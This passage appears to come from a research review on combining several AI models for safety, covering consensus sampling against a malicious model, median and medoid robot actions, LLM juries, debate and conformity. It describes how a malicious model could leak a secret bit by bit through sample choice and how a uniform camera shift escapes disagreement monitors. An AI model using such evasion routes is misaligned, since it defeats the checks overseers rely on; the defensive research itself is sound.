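| Consensus sampling, 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

The 33% follows from the design, since one source in three was unsafe. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for each 0% runs up to 12%, so the experiment alone can't show that unsafe images would be rare. The theory is stronger evidence. It predicts that the system should almost never return a doctored image, because the two ordinary sources gave those images practically no probability. It also predicts an abstention rate of 50% with one round, halving with each further round, so seeing no abstentions after four rounds was slightly lucky.

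These conditions were close to ideal. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The unsafe source was easy to catch because it put all its probability on a single image and reported that probability accurately. A model that drew doctored images while reporting the ordinary model's probabilities would pass the test, and Kalai and colleagues exclude such false reports from their analysis.

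A separate simulation with strings of 64 random bits shows that the result depends on how often the safe models produce the secret by chance. They produced a one-bit secret half the time, so the method had little basis for rejecting it. The method suppressed longer secrets more strongly.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and risk builds up with repeated use. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and the bound allows 44 failures in a million at each, the total may reach about 4.4%. Secrets can also leak a little at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that a malicious model can only influence which of R samples from the safe models the system returns, if any. That choice can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds. The credit card number had 67 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out leaking the whole number over 29 responses.

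### When the models hardly overlap

Two good language models may overlap very little on long texts. Suppose one model uses a certain punctuation style 60% of the time and another uses it 40% of the time, with each choice independent of the earlier ones. For one choice, their overlap is 0.8. After 100 choices it is about 0.04, and the system needs more than 200 rounds to bring the abstention bound below 1%. After 1,000 choices it is less than one in a billion, and the system practically always abstains. Real models probably overlap more, because a good model tends to continue in the style the text has already used. Even so, Kalai and colleagues report that earlier experiments found very little overlap between models trained in the same way on different data.

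The method grew out of work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) trained two language models on separate halves of a dataset. A protected passage that appears in only one half should be improbable under the model trained on the other half, so the combined model should rarely reproduce it. The experiment combined the two models at each token, which avoids abstention, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than either one alone.

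Combining at each token weakens the guarantee, though. If the two models overlap by 95% at every token, the combined model can be up to 1/0.95 times as likely as either of them to choose a given token, and so up to about 28,000 times as likely to write a given 200-token passage. This may be tolerable for copyright, since the chance of reproducing a passage by accident shrinks faster with length than this factor grows. It is less reassuring when a single word can cause the harm, such as "ammonia", which an honest model might write once in 10,000 replies.

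Models with different training are less likely to share a flaw, but their outputs also overlap less. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the final text while several large models supply short hints or check the result, so that the outputs all come from much the same distribution. The method also suits short, tightly specified outputs. Two models that usually agree on a yes-or-no decision overlap a great deal, but their long explanations of that decision may have almost no overlap. A developer can also multiply the acceptance ratio by a constant, capping the result at 1, which makes abstention rarer but raises the risk bound by the same factor.

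*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention altogether. If every round fails, its variant goes back to the rejected samples and returns one of those with the highest acceptance ratios. Its risk bound has an extra term for this,

(1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that a sample chosen in this way is unsafe. With adequate overlap, the term is small. But if Z is only 0.001, the variant has to fall back on rejected samples 96% of the time even after 44 rounds, and these are the cases in which the original method would have refused to answer.

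In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, the original abstained in 72% of runs, returned a safe model's response in 20%, and returned an unsafe model's response in about 8%. The variant returned a safe model's response in 83% of runs and an unsafe model's response in about 17%. When the unsafe models colluded, their share rose to about 16% for the original and 32% for the variant. A response from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful, but the variant returned about twice as many of them in both settings.

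## Does choosing a median or typical action make robots safer?

Robot movements are easier to combine than essays because each movement is a list of numbers. The distance between two lists shows roughly how differently the robot would move, so an aggregate can return a median or a medoid without a judge or an embedding. But the median of several safe movements can be unsafe.

### Movements in short batches

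A policy is a program that turns a robot's observations into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. One pass through such a model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, but the motors need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes the usual solution. The policy predicts a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, that covers about half a second to two seconds, and the robot executes one chunk while the model computes the next.

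The policy cannot respond to new events while the robot executes a chunk. If someone bumps the arm, only the low-level motor controllers react, and they push the arm back to its planned positions whether or not that is appropriate.

Many policies generate a chunk by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Different noise gives a different chunk, so a developer can draw several samples for one situation, as with a language model. The samples can differ a lot without any being wrong. *SEAM* (2026) gives the example of an object that the robot can grasp from above or from the side.

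### The middle of left and right

Suppose a robot arm has to get past an obstacle that extends 5 cm to either side of its path. One in 10,000 of the policy's samples goes straight ahead and crashes. The rest are split evenly between passing 10 cm to the left of the centre and 10 cm to the right. The table shows how often the arm crashes under different rules for choosing an action.

| Rule | Crash rate |
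|---|---|
| One sample | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mean of five samples | 63% |
| Median or medoid of five samples | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| Most common direction among five samples | about 4 in 100 million |

The mean crashes whenever three samples go one way and two the other, because it then passes only 2 cm from the centre.

The median and the medoid (the sample with the smallest total distance to the others) fail less often, but still do worse than a single sample. If one of the five samples goes straight ahead and the others split evenly between left and right, the bad sample is in the middle, so both methods choose it. An even number of samples is far worse for the median, which is then the average of the two middle values. With four samples, two go left and two go right 37.5% of the time, and the median then hits the obstacle even though all four samples were safe.

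Real actions have several coordinates, such as a sideways position and a height. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately, so it can produce an action that no sample proposed. Suppose the same obstacle also extends 5 cm upwards, and three samples each take a different route around it.

| Action | Sideways (cm) | Height (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | −10 | 0 | passes on the left |
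| Sample 2 | 10 | 0 | passes on the right |
| Sample 3 | 0 | 12 | passes over the top |
| Mean | 0 | 4 | crashes |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0 | crashes |
| Medoid | 0 | 12 | passes over the top |

The coordinate-wise median combines the sideways position of the third sample with the height of the other two. The medoid is always one of the samples, and here it is the third, because it is 15.6 cm from each of the other two, while they are 20 cm apart.

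A coordinate-wise median can still work well on ordinary tasks. In *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict the median of each coordinate directly. It succeeded in 99.3% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the highest average among the methods they compared. Those tasks may rarely involve a choice between such different routes.

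*Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with selection for two world action models, which predict a robot's actions and the camera images that will follow. Each model generated eight candidates. The robot executed either a weighted average of the candidates' actions or the actions of the single candidate whose predicted future was closest to the average of all eight predictions.

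| Model | No aggregation | Weighted average of actions | One selected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | 66.6% | 64.9% | 67.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 90.2% | 86.4% | 93.0% |

Averaging did worse than not aggregating. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging blurs different plans together, and they point out that rotations don't average like ordinary numbers. For example, the mean of 350° and 10° is 180°, although the two directions are only 20° apart.

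### KeyStone

KeyStone, a system that Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Geometry Guided Self-Consistency for Physical AI*, also selects one sample instead of averaging. It works in four steps:

1. The model processes the current images and the instruction once.
2. It generates several chunks in parallel, each from different random noise.
3. The software measures the straight-line distance between every pair of chunks and sorts them into two clusters.
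4. The robot executes the medoid of the larger cluster, then the process starts again.

The method relies on good chunks being similar to one another and bad ones being scattered. Dai and colleagues checked this for one model by executing many sampled chunks and continuing each attempt to the end of the task. The chunks that led to success were close together.

KeyStone raised the success rate in all seven tested combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.0 to 13.3 percentage points. The largest gain was for Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, which went from 50.0% to 63.3% on one set of simulated tasks. The smallest was for a model that already succeeded 96.8% of the time, and was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. KeyStone removed 14% to 42% of the failures, depending on the combination. Doubling the number of samples changed the gains by less than one percentage point in the five combinations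 where this was tested, so most of the remaining failures were probably not unlucky draws.

Generating several chunks took hardly any extra time. Most of the computation goes into processing the images, which the model does only once, and the chunks are small enough for a graphics processor to generate in parallel. Four of the six models could generate 16 chunks in nearly the same time as one, and the other two could generate four. Choosing among the chunks added at most a few hundred microseconds. These figures apply when each robot has its own processor. Several robots sharing one would have less spare capacity.

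Dai and colleagues warn that KeyStone, like any majority vote, can amplify an error when most of the samples are wrong. It could also fail when it skips the clustering step. If the mean of the samples is close to the overall medoid, KeyStone assumes there is only one cluster and returns that medoid. In the obstacle example, two samples going left, two going right and one going straight ahead would pass this check because the mean and the medoid both point at the obstacle, so the robot would crash. Real chunks contain around a hundred numbers and may rarely split so evenly, but we can't tell from the published success rates how often this happens.

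### Predictions from successive moments

KeyStone's samples all depend on the same camera images, so one bad image can skew all of them. Predictions the policy made at different moments are less exposed to this. If the policy runs again before a chunk has finished, the chunks overlap, which gives several predictions for the same moment. Temporal ensembling combines them, usually with a weighted mean. *NestDex* (2026), a system for robot hands, uses this method to smooth the transitions between chunks.

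*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaces the weighted mean with a coordinate-wise median, which takes one line of code and no retraining. The main reason is the median's higher breakdown point, the share of inputs that a fault or an attacker must corrupt to push a statistic arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point is one half. With M predictions, the mean's is 1/M, because a single corrupted prediction can move the mean any distance.

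If fewer than half of the predictions are corrupt, the median in each coordinate stays between the lowest and highest clean predictions, however extreme the corrupt ones are. If it were higher than every clean prediction, more than half of all predictions would lie below it, which is impossible for a median. It can't be lower than every clean prediction for the same reason.

Jiang tested this in simulation. In the main setup, the policy predicted 16 steps at a time and ran again every two steps, so seven or eight predictions covered nearly every moment. An attacker made small, carefully computed changes to the camera images during several consecutive runs out of every seven. Across 53,704 time steps in which some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupt, the median always stayed within the range of the clean predictions, while the mean fell outside it in 81% to 93% of those steps.

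The largest improvement came on a task where a robot arm puts a can into a bin. When the attacker corrupted three of every seven runs, the success rate was 33.5% with the mean and 67.5% with the median, over 200 episodes each. Across 25 combinations of task, settings and level of corruption, the median never did worse than the mean, and it did significantly better in 15. Without corruption, the two performed about equally well.

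The median almost always produced an action that the policy had not proposed. On the can task with two of every seven runs corrupted, it exactly matched a prediction in 0.03% of the affected time steps, although it was usually close to one of the predictions. With the same rate of corruption, two versions of the medoid succeeded in 94% and 96% of 50 episodes, compared with 88% for the median and 60% for the mean. In larger tests, the medoids and the median did not differ significantly.

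The proof also doesn't guarantee that every action between two clean predictions is safe. In the obstacle example, the obstacle lies between clean predictions of 10 cm left and 10 cm right. Jiang simulated an attacker who kept the median inside the clean range but pushed it in a consistent direction from one step to the next. When three of seven runs were corrupt, this reduced the success rate on a task of fitting a nut onto a peg from 98% to 65%.

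Blank camera images are a more ordinary fault. When two images in every seven were blank, success on the can task fell from 100% to 51% with the mean and to 69% with the median. With three blank, the rates were 12% with the mean and 18.5% with the median, and with four, neither method succeeded. A policy that sees a blank image often proposes a wrong action that is still within the range of the clean predictions, so taking the median doesn't filter it out.

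### A shift that nobody can see

Temporal ensembling can't correct an error that affects every prediction equally. Suppose a camera has slipped, and three predictions that should be 10, 11 and 12 cm become 40, 41 and 42 cm. The median, mean and medoid all move from 11 to 41 cm, and the predictions are as close together as before.

Jiang states as a theorem that if every prediction shifts by the same amount b, the mean, median and medoid also shift by b, while any measure that depends only on the differences between predictions stays the same. Comparing the predictions therefore cannot reveal this common-cause failure, however large b is.

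A printed pattern in the robot's surroundings can come close to causing such a shift, because it looks much the same in every camera image. Jiang simulated one on the can task. The success rate was 19% with both the mean and the median, and the two methods had different outcomes in only three of 200 episodes. With a stronger pattern that cut success to 4%, one published disagreement monitor never raised an alarm, and another raised one in 2% of episodes.

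An independent measurement, such as one from a second camera or a sensor in the arm, could reveal the shift. Unlike another vote based on the first camera's images, it wouldn't share that camera's fault.

### Different wordings of one instruction

Giving each voter a different wording of the same request can protect a language model from the few wordings that trigger a harmful reply. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this with robots. They gave the policy the same camera images with four wordings of an instruction, and the robot executed the medoid of the four resulting actions, which is the action closest overall to the others.

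For OpenVLA, the weaker of the two policies, this reduced the success rate by 16.8 percentage points. The table gives the results over 250 simulated episodes per method. The training wording is the exact instruction used in the policy's final training.

| Source of the action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Training wording, one output | 85.6% |
| Training wording, medoid of four samples | 86.4% |
| Training wording and three paraphrases, medoid | 68.8% |
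| One paraphrase, medoid of four samples | 58.0% |
| Three paraphrases, medoid | 53.2% |
| One paraphrase, one output | 47.6% |

The policy had learned each task with only one wording, so every paraphrase was unfamiliar. Medoid selection does not take into account which wording produced each action. It chose the action from the training wording in only 28% of cases, hardly more than the 25% expected from a random choice, so the robot usually carried out an action produced by a paraphrase.

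Li and colleagues explain the loss in terms of bias and variance. Each wording has its own bias, and combining samples from one wording reduces only the variance. This explains why voting raised the results for a paraphrase from 47.6% to 58.0% but left them far below 85.6%. Combining different wordings helps only if their biases are small or cancel out, and neither was true here.

A stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did not reliably benefit from the method. Its success rate rose from 88.6% to 90.0% on a set of tasks with an extra mug on the table, a difference that could be due to chance. On tasks where only the instruction specified the goal, the rate fell by 4 percentage points. On many other tasks, the policy could infer the goal from the scene, so the wording hardly mattered. In one set of tasks, it fetched the right object 96% of the time even when the instruction named the wrong one.

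Training on more varied instructions worked much better than voting. After OpenVLA was trained on many paraphrases, rewording an instruction no longer measurably reduced its success rate. This one-time training took about an hour, whereas voting requires running the policy on four wordings at every step. For OpenVLA-OFT, voting took about three times as long as a single run.

Given this result, a developer should measure how each voter performs alone before combining them. Rewording may not always make robots less reliable, though. Li and colleagues tested policies that had learned ten instructions at a time, and a policy with more varied training might respond to paraphrases more evenly.

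### Successful robots still hit things

All of these studies measure whether the robot completed its task, not how often it moved dangerously. A robot can fail to pick up a can without endangering anyone, or hit someone's hand and still pick it up. The results for KeyStone, median temporal ensembling and the paraphrase vote also come from simulation. Most of their comparisons use at most a few hundred episodes, far too few to reveal a movement that injures someone once in 10,000 episodes.

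Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published navigation agents, which follow written directions through simulated buildings. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful trips included contact with a wall or another obstacle. Simulators often let an agent slide along whatever it hits. When Pham and colleagues turned this off, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points.

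They also found that an agent's scores for its possible actions predicted collisions less well than distances from a depth camera and the agent's recent movements. When a collision was likely, the actions close to the agent's first choice rarely included a safe alternative. This limits what voting can do, because no rule can select a safe candidate if the agent hasn't proposed one.

A simple guard that used the depth camera to check for collisions before each forward step worked much better. If the agent was about to hit something, the guard blocked the step, turned the agent towards free space and returned control to it. With sliding turned off, this removed 62% to 98% of the steps that caused collisions, and it raised success rates because the agents got stuck less often. The guard doesn't depend on whether the agent's samples agree, so it can block even a step they all agree on. It can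 still miss obstacles, and Pham and colleagues don't present it as a guarantee.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise reports safety violations and their total cost alongside task success, for robots that find and fetch objects. Neither study tests whether choosing a median or medoid action reduces collisions, but the same measurements would show whether it does. Unsafe force would need separate tests, since the simulator Pham and colleagues used registers blocked movement but doesn't model the physics of an impact.

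### Disagreement as a reason to stop

Samples can be useful even if the robot doesn't execute their median. If they disagree strongly, the robot can stop, plan again or call a person. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) treats unfamiliar camera images and widely varying sampled actions as warning signs. An alarm that required both signs predicted 91% of failures. An alarm that required only one caught more failures, and caught them sooner, but also raised more false alarms. The paper recommends the one-sign alarm for robots that could endanger people or damage expensive objects.

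The remaining 9% of failures could include the worst ones, since a policy can be consistently wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses two detectors. One flags erratic changes in the policy's actions over time. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, which is needed to catch a robot that confidently repeats a useless action. Ruan and colleagues found a related problem in world action models. When a robot gets stuck, the scene stops changing and becomes easy to predict, so on some tasks the failed attempts looked more consistent than the successful ones.

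A warning can also come without extra samples. *ActProbe* (2026) trains a small model to predict failure from the chunks the policy already outputs, and this model often raises an alarm before the failure is visible.

Disagreement can also be harmless, as with two good routes around an obstacle. *Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the predicted consequences of actions instead of the actions themselves. The system samples three chunks of actions and uses a world model to predict what the camera would see after each. The robot executes a chunk only up to the point where the predictions start to diverge, then plans again.

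On 24 simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of one policy from 88.1% to 91.3%. Selecting the most typical candidate without changing the length of the chunks lowered it to 86.3%, while doing both gave 93.5%. Much of the benefit may have come from executing longer chunks, because a fixed length of eight or ten actions instead of the usual five reached 92.9%. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 67% to 72%, but with only 100 attempts per method, the difference could easily be chance.

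Handing control to a person can itself be dangerous. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, discusses an existing training method in which several copies of a policy propose actions, and a human expert takes over if the copies disagree too much or their average is too far from the expert's own action. People need time to react, and a sudden change of command can make a moving robot lose its balance. Stopping suddenly could presumably do the same to a walking robot, so some robots need a safe movement to perform when they abstain.

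Kobayashi replaces the sudden switch with a compromise between the proposals of the expert and the copies. The rule minimises

Σ |aₖ − c|ᵖ,

where aₖ is one coordinate of proposal k and c is the compromise. It gives the median as p approaches 1, the mean at p = 2 and the midpoint between the two most extreme proposals as p becomes very large. The system chooses p from the way the proposals are spread out. This makes transitions smoother, but it can bring back the problem of averaging. If half the proposals go 10 cm left, half go 10 cm right and all have equal weight, the formula for p selects the midpoint, which is the obstacle.

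## Do juries and debates catch errors that a vote misses?

If one model in a panel of five gives the right answer for a good reason, a vote discards both the answer and the reason. People try to avoid this by deliberating, and developers have borrowed several forms of deliberation. In a jury, several models separately judge an output that another model proposed. In a discussion, models see one another's answers and revise their own. In an adversarial debate, two models argue against each other and a judge picks the winner.

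### What Condorcet assumed

The classic argument for juries is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem, which is the basis of the one-half threshold for majority votes. It assumes that a question has two possible answers and that voters are competent (each is right with the same probability, above one half) and independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows.

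The two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* concludes that independence therefore arguably fails in every courtroom. Votes may be independent once the shared evidence is held fixed, but then competence fails, because some evidence, such as a convincing liar's testimony, misleads most jurors. A very large jury is therefore right only about as often as the evidence points the right way, and repeated samples from one model have a similar limit.

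Deliberation can make jurors more competent, because they learn things they didn't know, but it also makes them less independent. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) proposes a model in which each juror adds up the evidence they have and votes for the side it favours. For example, three jurors might have one piece of evidence each, worth +3, −1 and −1, where positive numbers favour the right verdict. Without discussion, they vote two to one for the wrong verdict. If they share all their evidence, each has a total of +1 and votes for the right verdict.

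If the three jurors' evidence is instead worth −1.5, +1 and +1, the right verdict wins by two votes to one without discussion. But if only the misleading piece is easy to explain, discussion leaves the other two jurors with −0.5 each, and all three vote for the wrong verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann identify four conditions in which deliberation can do harm: jurors start with entirely separate evidence, they share badly but absorb well, some evidence is far easier than the rest to share, or some is far easier to absorb. In all four, the harm arises because the group gives too much weight to the most widely known evidence.

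### Juries that vote separately

An early test of language-model juries was encouraging. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had three fairly small models vote on whether an answer matched a reference answer, then compared the verdicts with people's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of questions, the jury scored 0.763 and GPT-4, the most powerful judge they tested, scored 0.627. The jury also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

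Voting accounted for little of this improvement. Each of the three jurors alone beat GPT-4, with scores from 0.726 to 0.749, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. On another set of questions, one juror alone scored higher (0.873) than the whole jury (0.867).

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports a much larger test with 16 small open models. Each model judged 64,824 solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, with the reference answer in its prompt. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of ten three-model juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. The difference of 0.06 percentage points is about 39 judgements, and is half the standard error the paper reports for a single score.

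They conclude that the best judges share most of their mistakes, but some of these may be errors in the automatic marking. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, six strong judges from two model families all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when they reasoned before answering, even though they only had to check a solution against the reference answer. If the software misread some of the solutions, that could explain why the scores were so similar, and no jury could have scored much higher.

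Accepting a wrong solution accounted for 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors, or roughly 6 or 7 in every 100 judgements. A safety jury with the same tendency would let harmful outputs through more often than it blocked harmless ones.

Adding jurors does not help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models had only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes, about the same as the nine-judge panel described earlier. Changing the members helped more. Starting with the five or seven most accurate models and replacing at most two of them raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd individually, but they helped because the models they replaced had largely duplicated one another. Finding these swaps required an answer key to compare the panels.

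### Why discussion adds little to a vote

Discussion should do better than separate votes, since a model can correct itself after reading a better argument. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tests how much discussion adds. Five copies of a model answered a question, then saw one another's answers and answered again, for up to five rounds, before a final vote. Choi, Zhu and Li compared the result with a vote on the first answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

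| Model | One copy | Best form of discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's whole advantage came from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and discussion scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods were level at about 73%. For Llama, the vote still led by about two percentage points when arithmetic was excluded.

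Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. For example, if each of five agents has six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, each answers correctly 60% of the time. Each agent then sees all five first answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. On average, three of the five are right, so the agent's counts become nine to six, which is still 60%. The belief can move either way in any one discussion, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it a martingale.

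When five such agents vote on their first answers, the vote is right 68.3% of the time. If they discuss for one round before voting, it is right 67.5% of the time. Each agent is as accurate after the discussion as before, but all five have seen the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The argument makes the strong assumption that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. When Choi and colleagues used an answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%. This suggests that discussion could add a lot if models could identify which answers to keep. Discussion did slightly better than voting on medical questions when the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% against 82.4%).

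Some of the apparent benefit of discussion comes from answering twice. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) put 4,900 questions to five GPT-4o agents. When the agents disagreed, they reconsidered their answers, either alone or after reading the others' full reasoning. Agents reconsidering alone changed 37% of their answers. The majority vote was right on 76.22% of all questions before reconsideration and 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone. Discussion also gave 77.35% but used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong.

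In *SLMJury*, Laddha and colleagues had groups of three judges criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and every group scored below its strongest member. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The best group of three different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 percentage points below its strongest member. When the three judges initially disagreed, the others' criticism led a correct member to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

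### Giving in to the group

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported that people often abandon a correct judgement when a unanimous group contradicts them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the same tendency in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading that other models, which were fictitious, had given a different answer. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to its peers' wrong one.

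| Peers' answers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. But even when a model had kept its answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned it 14.7% of the time on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Peers were less persuasive when they merely sounded certain than when they stated their answer plainly, and slightly more persuasive when they added a one-line reason.

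*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested also conformed, mainly when the group's answer was close to the model's own. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. Wrong answers that models switch to are hard to spot because the models give them an average probability of 0.92, according to *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026).

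Conformity can make a group safer when the dangerous output is a rare bad sample. If four agents refuse a harmful request and a fifth complies, discussion will probably bring the fifth into line, although a vote would also overrule it. Conformity is dangerous when four agents share a mistake and only the fifth is right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. In a test that Hao and colleagues constructed, agents were right only 14.0% of the time when one of their four peers was correct, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were.

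If the fifth agent gives in, the group becomes unanimous, and the aggregate loses the disagreement that might have made it abstain.

Hussain and Nielbo tried five kinds of instruction to make models more stubborn, and whenever one clearly helped models keep right answers, it also made them reject more corrections. On MMLU, the strongest published method raised the share of right answers kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Having models reason through the question before answering raised both shares, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively. This worked only on MMLU, where models can often derive the answer. On the other two benchmarks, reasoning had the same trade-off as the instructions.

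### One objector against a majority

A judge deciding a debate need not count how many supporters each side has. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries only to win. The researchers intended the game mainly for training. If honesty is the best way to win, the trained agents should give honest answers even when no debate follows. A developer could also use debate to check individual outputs.

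Their example of counting prime numbers shows how one objector can defeat a false claim. Alice states how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which half it is. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether it is prime and whether Alice's figures add up.

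Even if a hundred other models supported Alice's total, Bob could still lead the judge to the false step. Bob would have lost a majority vote. If any voter could veto an output, Bob could have blocked this one, but a mistaken or malicious voter would have the same power. In a debate, an objection counts only if the judge checks it and finds it correct.

Irving and colleagues also state a general result for an idealised judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters, it can settle anything in PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Real debaters are not perfect, and Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy.

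The judge doesn't need to know the answer or follow the whole argument, but must get the last disputed step right. The judge must also wait until there are no more objections. In another of the paper's examples, Bali looks like the best holiday until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would choose the wrong destination. Finally, one refuted step must be enough to defeat a claim, however many models support it.

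The method also needs an objector who can find the flaw and show it to the judge. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true. The claim seems plausible for a security hole, because the objector can demonstrate a working attack to the judge. It is much less clear for a plan whose harm would appear only years later, because there may be no single step that settles the argument.

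"AI safety via debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the two debating agents revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The conditions favoured debate, because an agent could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't invent one, whereas a language model can make up a fact.

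Debates in ordinary language offer some support. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which non-expert judges became more accurate after hearing expert debaters, especially debaters optimised for persuasiveness. They point out that this gain depends on how readily the judge changes its answer. If a developer makes the judge harder to sway to protect it from pressure, it may also ignore an honest objector. Their results suggest that a judge does best when it can work out the disputed point for itself.

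The group discussions in *SLMJury* did not test this design, because no agent was assigned to oppose a claim and no separate judge ruled on the objections. When a group failed to agree, the majority decided, so a lone objector could win only by persuading the others.

### Majority, unanimity or veto?

None of these experiments measures rare, severe errors. They report average accuracy or agreement with people, and even *SLMJury* is too small to measure such rare errors. If a judge made no errors in 64,824 judgements, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about one in 21,600.

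An invented jury of three can still illustrate the effect of the voting rule. Of every 100 catastrophic outputs, all three jurors object to 70, two object to 10, one objects to 15 and none object to 5. Each juror also objects by mistake to 2% of harmless outputs, independently of the others. A majority rule blocks an output if at least two jurors object, and a single-veto rule blocks it if at least one does. Under a unanimity rule, the jury decides only if all three agree, and otherwise a person decides. In the last row of the table, which borrows from debate, any juror can object, but the objection counts only if a separate judge upholds it. The judge upholds 90% of sound objections and 10% of mistaken ones.

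| Rule | Catastrophic outputs released, of 100 | Harmless outputs blocked, per million | Harmless outputs sent to a person, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 20 | about 1,200 | 0 |
| Single veto | 5 | about 58,800 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 5, plus any the person approves | 8, plus any the person blocks | about 58,800 |
| Objection upheld by a judge | 14.5 | about 5,900 | 0 |

The veto does much better than a majority vote on catastrophic outputs because it catches the 15 that only one juror recognises. But it also blocks almost 6% of harmless outputs, so if one output in a million is catastrophic, nearly every objection is a false alarm. A unanimity rule sends these outputs to a person, who may become careless after thousands of false alarms.

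Having a judge review each objection removes 90% of the false alarms, but the judge may also reject sound objections. If the judge upheld fewer than about 84% of sound objections, this rule would release more catastrophic outputs than a plain majority vote. The experiments above don't show how often a judge would uphold a sound objection to a rare catastrophic output.

No rule in the table stops the five catastrophic outputs that no juror objects to. An adversarial debater might catch some of them, because its task is to look for flaws, while a juror only gives a verdict. The debater would still miss any flaw it could not recognise. Under any rule, jurors should record their objections before they see one another's verdicts, because a model is especially likely to give in to the others when it alone is right.

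## How can an attacker exploit or defeat an aggregate?

An attacker can do more damage than random failures because the attacker chooses the input and sometimes controls a voter. A majority vote works well against an attacker who has corrupted a few voters, but badly against one who has found an input that makes every voter fail. It delays an attacker who keeps trying. An aggregate also has parts that a single model lacks, and an attacker can target each of them.

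### New parts to attack

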